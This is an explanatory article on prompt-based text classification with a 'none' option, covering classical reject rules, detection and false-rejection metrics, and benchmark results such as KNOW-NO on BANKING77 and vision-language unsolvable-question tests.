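# Does a "none" option make language models reject inputs that fit no category?

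## Classifying with a prompt, and what a "none" option adds

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one of several categories. For example, it can match a customer's message to the department that handles it, a scanned page to "invoice" or "letter", or a news report to a type of event. The older way to automate this is to train a classifier, a program that learns the categories from examples people have sorted by hand. A large language model, which has learned to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large amount of it, can do the job without such examples. The user puts the category names and the input in the prompt (the text the model receives), and the model continues it with a category name.

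Larson and Leach (2026) print such a prompt in full in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. They used it to sort scanned pages into sixteen types. The prompt begins by giving the model the role of a document categorization system. It then lists the sixteen category names, from "advertisement" to "specification", followed by an instruction to respond with only the category name in a fixed format, and then the text of the page. A program matches the reply against the sixteen names. The categories named in the prompt are the *label list*.

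*TextReasoningBench* (2026) puts the same procedure into a formula:

ŷ = argmax p(y | prompt(x)), over all y in Y

Here x is the input, Y is the label list, and p(y | prompt(x)) is the probability that the model assigns to label y given the prompt. The answer ŷ is the label with the highest probability. The formula always returns a member of Y, so if x is a cake recipe and Y is a list of banking requests, the answer is a banking request. In practice, models generate free text, so a reply can fall outside the list. Larson and Leach count such a reply as an error in their ordinary test. Some prompts restrict the reply further. In *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without training examples, the prompt assigns each label a letter, and the instructions are to choose "the single best option" and reply with exactly one letter.

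### Closed and open sets

All of this is *closed-set* classification, which assumes that every input belongs to at least one known category. *Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that this often fails in practice because new kinds of input turn up once a classifier is in use. *Open-set* classification drops this assumption. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines the open-set problem as both accurately classifying inputs from known categories and detecting inputs from unknown ones.

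An input is *in-scope* if it belongs to a listed category and *out-of-scope* if it belongs to none, even if its subject is close to a listed one. Many papers call out-of-scope inputs "out-of-distribution" (OOD), a term from trained classifiers, where it means an input unlike the training data. A model that classifies by prompt usually has no training data for the particular task, so the label list alone determines what is in-scope. The same question about mortgages can be in-scope for one bank's list and out-of-scope for another's.

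A prompt can provide for out-of-scope inputs with a *none label*, an extra entry in the list such as "none of the above" or "other", or with a *none instruction*, a sentence telling the model to answer "none" if nothing fits. When Larson and Leach tested pages from outside their sixteen types, they added the none label "none_of_the_above" and a sentence restricting its use to documents that belong to none of the sixteen. A *rejection* is an answer that assigns the input to no listed category. Larson and Leach accept as rejections both the none label and a name the model made up, such as "certificate", which their ordinary test would have marked wrong.

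Work on trained classifiers gives some reason to doubt that one more label is enough. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, argues that "unknown" cannot simply be an extra class, because no training data can show how unknown inputs are distributed. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, tested an extra class on their dataset CLINC150. It holds short requests to a digital assistant, of which 22,500 fall under 150 kinds of request and 1,200 are out of scope, meaning they fall under none. They trained classifiers with a 151st class for out-of-scope requests, using 100 examples of it. BERT, a language model of that period that they fine-tuned for the task, labelled 96.9% of the in-scope requests correctly but recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. With 250 out-of-scope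 training examples, it recognised 59.2%.

Part of Dalitz's objection does not apply to a "none" label in a prompt. The label's meaning comes from its words, which refer to the rest of the list, so it needs no examples. Only experiments can show whether a model uses the label that way.

### The classical reject option

The idea that a classifier may decline to answer is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when it should. Let p be the probability of the most probable category, so that answering with that category is wrong with probability 1 − p. Set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a rejection at t, which makes t the price of rejecting relative to the price of an error. Answering then costs 1 − p on average, and rejecting costs t. Answering is no more expensive than rejecting when 1 − p ≤ t, which gives Chow's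 rule: accept the most probable category if

p ≥ 1 − t

and reject otherwise. If a misdirected message costs a bank ten minutes of staff time, and a message that someone has to sort by hand costs two, then t is 0.2 and the sorter should answer only at a probability of 0.8 or more. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the same figure and adds a useful observation: the rule needs to know only on which side of 0.8 the probability lies. A message at 0.88 and one at 0.96 get the same treatment.

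When rejections are penalized less, the threshold rises, so the classifier makes fewer errors but rejects more inputs. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the error-reject curve, the usual plot of this trade-off, where each point corresponds to a threshold. According to Dalitz, Chow's rule achieves the lowest possible rejection rate for a given error rate. That guarantee holds for true probabilities. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn against relying on the rule when a classifier has only estimated its probabilities from data, as is nearly always the case in practice.

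Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, where the classifier cannot tell which category is right, from *novelty rejection*, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. A complaint that a card payment to a landlord failed might belong under "cards" or "transfers", so a sorter could reject it for ambiguity. A request for football scores calls for novelty rejection. Chow assumed that all the classes are known, so his rule covers ambiguity but not out-of-scope inputs. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, accordingly treat the classical reject option as a closed-set method.

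Suppose a message is 90% likely to concern mortgages, which the list lacks, 9% likely to concern transfers and 1% likely to concern cards. A classifier that knows only transfers and cards has to divide the whole probability between them, so it gives transfers 0.9. That is above the threshold of 0.8, although the message very probably belongs to neither category. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that a threshold on the top probability can be arbitrarily bad for this reason. In their simplest case, all the listed categories are equally likely, so each gets the same share however probable the unlisted category is. The decision to reject should depend only on the probability of the unlisted category, but in this case that probability has no effect on it.

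Their own rule has two separate prices, c_in for rejecting an in-scope input and c_out for accepting an out-of-scope one. It rejects the input x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − p) + c_out · P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in

The first term measures doubt about which listed category is right. The second compares how likely such an input is to arise outside the listed categories with how likely it is to arise inside them. When c_out is zero, the second term vanishes and the rule reduces to Chow's rule, with t equal to c_in / (1 − c_in). But computing the second term requires P_out, the distribution of out-of-scope inputs, which nobody knows in advance.

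A prompt with a "none" label describes the same decision in ordinary words but omits the quantities the decision depends on. The model replies with a label and no probability, and the prompt doesn't specify how bad a rejection is compared with an error. A bank for which rejections do almost no harm and a bank for which they are nearly as bad as errors would send the same prompt and get the same answers. Whatever trade-off the model applies comes from its training and the prompt's wording. The result is one point on the error-reject curve, with no parameter for moving along it.

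The prompt's wording can supply part of what is missing. The sentence that Larson and Leach added also tells the model not to choose "none_of_the_above" when it is unsure between two of the sixteen categories, but to pick the likelier one. In the classical terms, their prompt allows novelty rejection but not ambiguity rejection. A prompt can also state the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-14B factual questions and a confidence threshold τ. A correct answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one lost τ, and "I don't know" earned nothing, so answering had a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded τ, which corresponds to Chow's 1 − t. At τ = 0.85, for example, a correct answer earned 0.15 points and a wrong one lost 0.85. They caution that such a rule creates an incentive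 but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right accurately, and training the model on this score brought no consistent gains.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Rejection is one form of *abstention*, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines as refusing to answer a query. The survey gives three reasons to abstain: the query has no good answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values. It also covers partial abstention, such as saying "I can't answer" and then guessing. Classification is much simpler, because the model either names a listed category or does not, and the usual reason to abstain is that no listed category is right.

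When a message fits a label on the list, a bank's message sorter with a none label can choose the correct label, choose a different one (a *wrong label*) or answer none (a *false rejection*). When a message fits no label, the sorter can answer none (a *correct rejection*) or assign a label anyway (a *wrong acceptance*). The messages below come from CLINC150, but the label list and the counts (900 in-scope and 100 out-of-scope messages) are invented for illustration.

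| Outcome | Message | Sorter's answer | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" | transfer | 810 |
| Wrong label | "how high are the rewards on my discover card" | account balance | 45 |
| Wrong acceptance | "what's the extended zipcode for my address" | change of address | 40 |
| Correct rejection | "how are my sports teams doing" | none | 60 |
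| False rejection | "how high are the rewards on my discover card" | none, although the list has "rewards balance" | 45 |

Three rates summarise how the sorter handles rejection. The *detection rate*, also called OOD recall, is the share of out-of-scope inputs that it rejects (here 60 of 100, or 60%). The *false rejection rate* is the share of in-scope inputs that it wrongly rejects (45 of 900, or 5%). *Rejection precision* is the share of rejections that are correct (60 of 105, or 57%).

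Papers differ in what they call these measures and in how they calculate them. The "abstention recall" in the survey by Wen and colleagues is similar to a detection rate, but its denominator also includes in-scope questions that the model answered wrongly, because they think it should have abstained on those too. For the sorter, that would be 60 of 145, or 41%. Someone who compares one paper's detection rate with another's abstention recall could mistake a difference in calculation for a difference between models.

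None of these rates means much alone. A sorter that rejects every message has a detection rate of 100%, but it is useless because its false rejection rate is also 100%. If it never rejects a message, both rates are zero. Overall accuracy is not enough either. The sorter in the table handles 870 of the 1,000 messages correctly. Without its none label, it would still handle 855 correctly, assuming the 45 falsely rejected messages then got their right labels, even though it would accept every out-of-scope message. A claim that a model rejects reliably therefore needs at least the detection rate and the false rejection rate, measured on the same model with the same prompt. Even these two rates mix how readily the model rejects inputs with how well it distinguishes those that fit a category from those that don't.

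### What a mistake costs in practice

The relative importance of the two rates depends on the use. For customer requests, Larson and colleagues reported accuracy on in-scope requests along with the detection rate. They worried less about false rejections because a wrong acceptance gives the customer a completely wrong response, while a false rejection only prompts them to try again or tells them what the system can do. That reasoning holds for a conversational assistant, but less well for a bank that sorts thousands of letters overnight and pays someone to go through the rejected ones.

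Document sorting is of the second kind. An archive contains types of page that nobody thought to list, and a misfiled page may never be found again.

In research annotation, a model applies a codebook, a set of written rules for coding texts, and the coded texts become data, including those in the fallback category. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines two published codebooks. One sorts news reports about political violence in Pakistan into twelve types, and its fallback category, "Other", makes up 6.5% of the corpus. The other sorts statements about European Council summits, and its fallback category, "Descriptive", makes up 60.5%. If a model had the invented sorter's detection rate of 60% and false rejection rate of 5% on both corpora, about 45% of the texts it placed in the fallback category would belong there in the first corpus, and about 95% in the second. Rejection precision therefore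 depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the model, and does not carry over from one corpus to another.

Choosing a software tool has the same structure. A model reads a user's request and a list of functions, which are outside programs it can call, and should call none if none fits the request. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about PlayStation games when the function only looks up Nintendo Switch games. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every function was irrelevant, top-tier models behaved correctly in 80.2% of cases on average, in effect a detection rate, and that error rates among open-source models reached 37.5%. The wrong calls tend to be plausible. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a model asked about traffic laws in Texas called a function named "lawsuit_search".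 *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the same pattern in a small model, which called the function closest in topic to the request and made up the details the user had not supplied. A wrong acceptance here runs a program on invented inputs, and if that program sends a payment or deletes a file, the mistake does far more harm than putting a message in the wrong queue.

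## When "none" is the correct answer

Suppose a bank's message sorter receives three messages that it cannot place. The first is "how are my sports teams doing". No category covers sport, so "none" is the correct answer. The second is "my FlexiPot has stopped paying". FlexiPot is the bank's name for a product (invented for this example). One of the listed categories fits, but the model cannot tell which because it does not know whether FlexiPot is a savings account or a card. The third is "I didn't receive the right amount of cash back", a real message from BANKING77, a public collection of 13,083 questions to an online bank under 77 categories. Löwe and Silcock (2026) point out in *Agentic Clustering* that it could mean a loyalty reward came up short or a cash machine paid out too little. If the list has a category for each, both fit equally well.

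Only the sports request is out of scope, and it needs a new category or a polite refusal. The FlexiPot message needs a line in the prompt explaining the product, and the cash-back message needs a question to the customer.

A prompt can easily blur these reasons. Read literally, the instruction "if unsure, answer unknown" covers the FlexiPot and cash-back messages but not the sports request, because a model can be quite sure that sport is not banking. An option worded "I don't know / none of the above" covers all three, so nobody can tell which reason led to a given answer. This also distorts measurement, because a test that treats the cash-back message as in-scope will count "unknown" as a false rejection even though the model followed the instruction.

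Larson and Leach dealt with part of this problem by forbidding "none" for hesitation between two categories. The prompt in *STEMVerse* (2026), a benchmark of science questions, is stricter. The model must sort questions into sub-fields such as immunology and ecology, with "Others" as a none label. If several sub-fields fit, it must choose the dominant one. If a question is vague, it must infer the likeliest meaning and never answer "unable to judge". "Others" is only for input that "does not clearly belong to any scientific category". The word "clearly" makes these rules conflict, because a vague question that is probably about immunology belongs in immunology under one rule and in "Others" under another.

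Löwe and Silcock's description of their none label focuses instead on how badly the categories must fit before the model rejects a text. It reserves the label for text that is "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit", which favours a listed category in doubtful cases.

### Near, far and reworded inputs

A *far* out-of-scope input comes from a different subject area, as the sports request does for a bank. A *near* one shares the subject area but belongs to a category missing from the list. For example, "What is the cashback rate for my credit card" is near if the list has a category for reward point balances but none for rates. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) call near inputs "in-domain but out-of-scope" and build two datasets to test them. The trained classifiers of that time did poorly on these inputs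 and on out-of-scope inputs in general, especially when the categories were finely divided and there were few training examples.

In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) cite later work in which trained classifiers detected far inputs almost perfectly. They concentrate on near inputs, which also resemble rare requests that nobody thought to list. Whether an input is near depends on the list of categories as much as on the input. For example, the digital-assistant dataset CLINC150 has categories in ten areas, from banking to cooking to small talk. Many everyday requests are near at least one of its categories, but most would be far from a bank's list.

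Inputs can also be unfamiliar without being out of scope. Sali and Toraman distinguish *semantic shift*, where inputs come from new categories, from *covariate shift*, where the inputs change, for example in wording, but the categories stay the same. A sorter should reject inputs from a new category and accept new wording for a known one. "Sorry i missed that" is a request for an assistant to repeat itself. CLINC150 has a category for such requests, so the sorter should accept it, but GPT-5-mini, the model in Löwe and Silcock's experiment, took it for an apology and rejected it. The sorter should reject "My report card was lost help!", which sounds like a message about a lost bank card but concerns a school report. A model that relies on wording alone could get both messages wrong.

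Both terms come from work on trained classifiers, where a new wording is one that does not appear in the training data. A prompt that gives only category names contains no sample wording, so nearly every input is to some degree a new wording. The model has to work out from a name like "card_arrival" which questions belong under it.

### Two ways to build a test

A test of rejection needs inputs that certainly belong to no listed category. Larson and colleagues collected theirs for CLINC150 from two sources. Some were queries that paid crowd workers had written for one of the 150 categories but that matched none. Others were responses to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. To keep the set varied, the team took at most four queries from each of these prompts. Checking the queries was slow because the checker had to know all 150 categories. Only about 69% of the queries from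 prompts aimed outside the categories actually fell outside them.

These inputs are natural in that people wrote them as requests, in the same style as the in-scope ones, but the writers were crowd workers following instructions, not customers. The test set's mix of 1,000 out-of-scope and 4,500 in-scope queries is also artificial, so it doesn't show how often real users ask for something unsupported.

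A *removed-label test* needs no new inputs. The researcher takes an input with a known category, deletes that category from the label list, and counts a wrong acceptance if the model picks any remaining category. Xu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs’ Classification Performance is Overclaimed*, did this with 1,000 messages from BANKING77, leaving the other 76 labels in place for each message. Sali and Toraman instead hid half of the categories for a whole test and treated every message from the hidden half as out-of-scope. They did the same with CLINC150, so a published result "on CLINC150" may come from hidden categories rather than the dataset's natural out-of-scope queries.

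The main advantage of deleting the correct category is that the same sentence can be an in-scope input with the full list and an out-of-scope input with the shortened one, so a model cannot succeed by noticing a difference in style. Larson and colleagues objected to earlier tests with held-out categories because the hidden inputs came from a few coherent classes that differed substantially from the listed ones, while natural out-of-scope queries covered a broad range and were often close in topic to the listed categories. In BANKING77, the risk is that hidden categories are too similar to the listed ones. All its categories concern one bank's services, so a listed category may also be correct for an input whose original category was hidden.

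Deleting only the message's own label exposes a test to this danger more than hiding a random half of the categories does. If a category has one near-twin, the first method always leaves the twin in the list, while the second leaves it there only about half the time.

A model tested on a public dataset may also have seen the deleted label in training. Xu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes replied with the missing BANKING77 category's exact name. To check for this, they replaced the underscores in all the label names with hyphens. Of the five models they tested, only Llama 3 (the version with 8 billion parameters) still wrote names with underscores, which led them to suspect that it had trained on the dataset. The other four used hyphens, but they may also have trained on it, since a model that follows instructions well would copy the hyphens anyway.

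### When a neighbouring label is good enough

The first example in Xu and colleagues' paper is the message "I need to activate my card." The June 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro choose "activate_my_card" when it is one of six categories offered. Without it, five categories remain: "refund_not_showing_up", "card_swallowed", "getting_spare_card", "lost_or_stolen_card" and "receiving_money". The models then choose "getting_spare_card".

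That answer is wrong on any ordinary reading. Someone who wants to activate a card already has it, so explaining how to order another would not help. The prompt partly caused the error, since it called for "the correct intent class name only" and included neither a "none" label nor an instruction to answer "none" when no label fit.

The full list makes the case less clear, because BANKING77 also has a category called "card_not_working", and a card that its owner has not activated does not work. A bank might want the message there if its help page for that category begins with "check that you have activated your card", but it would not if it uses the category for damaged chips. The model is given only the category's name, so it cannot tell which way the bank uses it.

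A remaining category can reasonably count as correct if a person who knew what each remaining category contained, and had never seen the deleted one, would file the message there and serve the customer properly. Some neighbouring categories clearly meet that standard. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, list the question "How long will it take for me to get my card?" under "card_arrival", and "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" under "card_delivery_estimate". If a researcher deletes "card_arrival", "card_delivery_estimate" fits the first question at least as well as the official label did. A model that chooses it is correct, but a removed-label test counts the choice as a wrong acceptance.

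Löwe and Silcock found an intermediate case by accident. Their system, running on Claude Opus 4.7, drew up its own categories for BANKING77. Its first list had three PIN categories, for resetting a forgotten PIN, unblocking one after too many wrong attempts, and setting one up on a new card. None covered a customer who wants a different PIN. When the system checked the list against new messages, it put "I would like to change my card PIN" in the nearest PIN category, but with a confidence of only 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 (a forced guess) to 5 (an obvious fit). It also noted that the list had no category for changing a PIN. After it added one, it put all 14 such messages in later checks there with confidence 5. The poor fit had shown up in the confidence score and the notes, so a test that records only the chosen label would have missed it.

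Other material doesn't have this problem. Xu and colleagues also removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions about children's stories. In one story, a family celebrates by buying Tom a cake. The other answer options are a car, new clothes and a baseball, so every remaining option is false once the cake is removed. For a third task, on equations from scientific papers, people removed any item in which a supposedly wrong equation might also be correct. The BANKING77 part of the study had no comparable check.

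The BANKING77 test also had no human comparison. Xu and colleagues show a person answering the activation example with "None of them is correct", but they measured human performance only on the story questions. Four people rejected 96% of those questions when given a none label and 97% when given a none instruction. People could well reject BANKING77 messages less often when faced with 76 closely related alternatives, but the rate is unknown.

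### What overlap does to a score

Let d be the share of test messages for which an acceptable neighbour remains in the list, and let r be the share of truly out-of-scope messages that a model rejects. If the model always takes an acceptable neighbour when there is one, the test will report a detection rate of

r · (1 − d)

At d = 20%, a perfect model scores 80%, and a model that rejects 75% of the messages that are truly out of scope scores 60%. Overlap can therefore make a fairly good model look mediocre, but it cannot explain a score as low as GPT-4o's best detection rate on BANKING77, which was about 6% in Xu and colleagues' tests. For GPT-4o's true rate to be even 50%, 88% of the messages would need an acceptable neighbour, which is hard to believe.

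Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. Sali and Toraman gave GPT-4o only the category names and a none label called "fallback", with half of each dataset's categories hidden. The model detected 66.0% of out-of-scope messages on BANKING77, 82.9% on CLINC150 and 92.3% on DSTC Finance, another collection of financial requests. They attribute the low BANKING77 scores to the quality of its labels. The shared subject area doesn't fully explain them, since DSTC Finance also covers a single field. The length of the list doesn't explain them on its own either, since the detection rate was again 92.3% in a separate run with 29 listed categories from DSTC Finance, not far from the 38 or so for BANKING77. But if overlap and bad labels explained the whole shortfall on BANKING77, about a third of the out-of-scope messages would need an acceptable answer in the list.

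Ying and Thomas provide the best available figures for comparison. They applied two automated methods to the 10,003 training messages of BANKING77. First, they trained a classifier and flagged 965 messages whose labels conflicted with its predictions. Second, they used a numerical measure of similarity to find pairs of messages with nearly the same meaning but different labels, which flagged 590 messages. Both methods flagged 127 of the same messages, so the total is 1,428, or 14% of the training messages.

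These are suspected errors, which nobody had checked by hand. The two methods proposed the same correction for only 80 of the 127 messages they both flagged. When Ying and Thomas removed all the suspects, a classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%, but this is weak confirmation because they also removed suspects from the test data, which made the test easier. The 590 messages matter most for a removed-label test, because each has a close match under another label, and that label stays in the list when the researcher deletes the message's own. They make up about 6% of the training data. The true overlap may be larger, since a second category can suit a message even if no similar sentence appears under it. Still, 6% or even 14% is well short of a third, so label quality probably explains only part of GPT-4o's difficulty with BANKING77.

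A plainly wrong label causes a different problem. The message "How many days processing new card?" is labelled "contactless_not_working", so deleting that label leaves the correct one, "card_delivery_estimate", in the list. The message is still in-scope, but the test counts a correct classification as an error.

CLINC150 has labeling errors of its own, among both its out-of-scope and in-scope queries. Löwe and Silcock found "give me the weather forecast for today" among the out-of-scope queries, although the dataset has a weather category. If a model chooses that category, its answer is scored as a wrong acceptance. Three queries about a lost school report card are labeled as reporting a lost bank card, and five about changing the name on a credit card account are labeled as changing a PIN. Rejecting any of these eight is scored as a false rejection. The report-card queries look like the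 crowd workers' mistakes that Larson and colleagues moved to the out-of-scope set in other cases, and the checkers probably missed them. The eight queries are less than 0.2% of the 4,500 in-scope test queries, so they barely affect the false rejection rate. But Löwe and Silcock found them while examining their own system's mistakes, and a systematic search might find more.

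## Offering "none" as a label or as an instruction

A prompt can put "none" in the label list or mention it only in the instructions. Xu and colleagues compared the two in the 2024 experiment that deleted labels from BANKING77, part of a benchmark they called KNOW-NO. The strongest models they tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, date from the first half of 2024, so the experiment is better evidence of how the two forms can differ than of how often current models reject inputs that fit no category.

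### The KNOW-NO experiment

KNOW-NO combines easy, moderate and hard material. The easy part is 1,000 multiple-choice questions about 250 children's stories from the MCTest collection. The moderate part is the 1,000 BANKING77 messages. For the hard part, EquInfer, the team removed equations from 1,049 passages in language-technology papers. The model is given about 1,000 words on either side of the gap and picks the missing equation from four options. GPT-4 wrote the three wrong equations, and the team kept an item only if GPT-4 itself mistook at least one of them for the correct equation.

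After deleting the correct answer, the team tried three prompts. One added "none-of-them" to the options. Another left the options alone and told the model to return "none-of-them" if it believed none was correct. The third did neither. Each model ran on every set three times, with the options in a new random order each time. The table gives the percentage of inputs on which each model passed the test and, for comparison, its ordinary accuracy (with the correct answer present and no "none" option).

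| Material and prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ordinary accuracy | 98.7 | 98.3 | 94.2 | 39.0 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Stories, none label | 80.2 | 49.8 | 43.1 | 4.3 | 40.0 | 96 |
| Stories, none instruction | 80.4 | 62.2 | 3.8 | 15.3 | 30.3 | 97 |
| Stories, no hint | 41.3 | 60.3 | 50.1 | 15.9 | 33.6 | 93 |
| BANKING77, ordinary accuracy | 69.4 | 65.8 | 42.5 | 39.0 | 45.1 | – |
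| BANKING77, none label | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | – |
| BANKING77, none instruction | 6.2 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | – |
| BANKING77, no hint | 1.6 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 9.3 | – |
| Equations, ordinary accuracy | 44.7 | 55.4 | 30.3 | 20.4 | 29.9 | – |
| Equations, none label | 1.9 | 8.7 | 38.9 | 9.1 | 5.8 | – |
| Equations, none instruction | 2.9 | 9.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – |
| Equations, no hint | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

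Neither form works better for every model. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did better with the instruction on all three kinds of material, although GPT-4o's margin on the stories was only 0.2 points. The three small open models did better with the label in six of nine comparisons. Llama 3 had the largest gap, scoring 43.1% on the stories with the label and 3.8% with the instruction. Xu and colleagues recommend the instruction for top models, which they think follow instructions better. They suspect that the small models rely on answer patterns from their training, where "none" would have appeared as an option. Both explanations are plausible, but five models are too few to establish a general rule.

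The four people each answered 25 story questions per prompt, giving 100 answers, so one answer is one percentage point and the differences between 93%, 96% and 97% mean little. The gap between people and GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance in the sample.

### Invented answers

Llama 3's collapse is partly due to the scoring, which counted only the exact reply "none-of-them" as correct with either hint. The small open models often gave the missing answer instead. For example, if the correct answer was Rick and the remaining options were A. Bob, B. James and C. Stephanie, Llama 3 might reply "C. Rick". When GPT-4o invented an answer, it used the unused letter D. None of the people attached a letter to an answer of their own.

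The reply "C. Rick" assigns the question to none of the listed options, so it counts here as a rejection. Xu and colleagues read the no-hint replies by hand and appear to have given credit for sensible new answers, which would explain why Llama 3 scored higher with no hint than with either hint. The hinted rows therefore understate how often the small models rejected, by an unknown amount, and can't be compared with the no-hint rows. In an automatic sorter, the outcome would depend on the program that reads the reply, and one that looks only at the letter would file "C. Rick" under Stephanie.

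### The missing false rejection rate

The prompts that kept the correct answer didn't offer "none", so the main comparison doesn't measure the false rejection rate. Neither does the study's summary score, OmniAccuracy, which averages the ordinary accuracy with the mean score over the three prompts without a correct answer. A model that answered "none-of-them" whenever it could would lose nothing on ordinary accuracy and gain a great deal on the other half of the score.

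A smaller side test puts an upper limit on false rejections. The team replaced one wrong option with "none-of-them" in a subset of 250 intact questions. GPT-4o still answered 99.6% of the story questions correctly, so it falsely rejected at most 0.4% of them. It also scored 80.2% in the main test, so on easy reading questions the none label let it catch most of the unanswerable ones while rejecting almost none of the answerable ones. By the same calculation, Claude 3 Opus falsely rejected at most 2.4% and Llama 3 at most 8.3%.

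The results for the equations were different. When "none-of-them" replaced a wrong equation, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 30.3% to 15.3%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. When the correct equation was missing, Llama 3 chose "none-of-them" for 38.9% of the questions, by far the best figure for the equations, but probably because it tended to pick that option whether or not a correct one was there. If it had chosen "none-of-them" equally often when the correct equation was present, and guessed among the three equations for the rest, it would have scored about 20%, which is still higher than its actual 15.3%.

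The team did not run the side test on BANKING77, where some labels overlap, so another label is sometimes acceptable after the official one is deleted. GPT-4o also chose the official label only 69.4% of the time when it was available. For the other messages, it already preferred a different label, so deleting the official one gave it no new reason to say "none". A perfectly consistent GPT-4o would therefore have answered "none" at most about 69% of the time, and less often given the overlap, which is still far above 1.8% or 6.2%.

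Sali and Toraman's 66.0% for GPT-4o on the same dataset, also with a none label, is much harder to reconcile with these figures. Their label list was half as long and had fewer nearly identical labels. The prompts also differ, since KNOW-NO's asks for the correct class name, which implies that there is one. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but they do show that GPT-4o can reject BANKING77 messages.

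### The same comparison with pictures

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their design avoids two of KNOW-NO's weaknesses. They also added the none option or instruction to the intact questions, and they removed by hand any item with a remaining option too similar to the deleted one. For example, they dropped a question about how the people in a photograph were related because "colleagues" remained after they deleted "friends".

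The benchmark has three parts. In 820 questions, the correct option is missing but the others suit the question, which corresponds to a near out-of-scope input. Another 919 questions come with the options of an unrelated question, which corresponds to a far out-of-scope input. In the remaining 356, the image is unrelated to the question. The main measure is *dual accuracy*, which requires the model to answer the intact question correctly and reject the unsolvable version for every rotation of the options, so a model rarely scores by guessing. A model that always rejects or never rejects scores zero.

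The next table shows dual accuracy in percent on the 820 questions with a missing answer, for seven of the 22 models. Each model's ceiling is its accuracy on the intact questions with the benchmark's usual prompt.

| Model | Ceiling | No hint | Added option | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 47.8 | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7 | 32.2 | 49.0 | 58.5 |
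| InternVL2-40B | 91.1 | 43.5 | 55.9 | 67.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | 87.7 | 28.5 | 56.0 | 34.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 55.1 |
| CogVLM-17B | 71.5 | 0.5 | 39.3 | 3.8 |

On these questions, 11 of the 22 models did better with the added option and 11 with the added instruction. The 40-billion-parameter InternVL2 scored 12 points higher with the instruction than with the option, while the 8-billion version scored 22 points lower. This fits Xu and colleagues' idea that stronger models make better use of an instruction. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also fit, though the difference between the two methods was only two or three points for those models.

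This comparison is imperfect. Along with the extra option, Miyai and colleagues added the sentence "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly," which they note elsewhere improves accuracy on intact questions but reduces rejection. The sentence may have made the added option less effective, most visibly for LLaVA-NeXT-34B, which did much worse with the option than with no hint. Miyai and colleagues themselves suggest that this model did worse because its training questions never had "None of the above" as the right answer. The added instruction also treats "none" partly as a label, since it tells the model to answer "F. None of the above", with a letter like any other option.

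CogVLM-17B shows why the intact questions matter. In an earlier round of the study, when given the instruction, it rejected nearly all the unsolvable questions but also answered "None of the above" to most of the intact ones. Judged by detection rate alone, it would have been the best model in the group. The instruction had a milder effect on several other models, which also rejected more of everything and became less accurate on intact questions.

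With the added option, 19 of the 22 models had higher dual accuracy on the far cases, where the options came from an unrelated question, than on the near ones, where only the correct option was missing. GPT-4o scored 68.9% on the far cases and 57.8% on the near ones.

### Pairs with no relation

*Relation extraction* has included a "none" answer for much longer. The model reads a sentence in which two things are marked, such as a person and a city, and names the relation between them from a fixed list that includes relations such as "born in" and "works for". It should answer "no relation" if none applies. Alam, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Realistic Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, point out that this answer covers both pairs with no relation at all and pairs whose relation is not on the list. They also consider it realistic for a large majority of pairs to have no relation of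 interest, whereas most intent datasets contain few out-of-scope inputs or none.

In 2023, Wan, Cheng and colleagues described in *GPT-RE* a strong tendency of language models to assign a relation where there is none, which they called "overpredicting". They tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, with a prompt that listed the relations, told the model to output NULL if none applied, and gave worked examples. With examples spread fairly evenly over the labels, the model's F1 score (which combines the share of its predicted relations that are correct with the share of real relations it finds) was lower on datasets with more NULL pairs: 70.0 with 17% NULL pairs, 32.5 with 79%, 17.9 with 90% and 9.0 with 96%.

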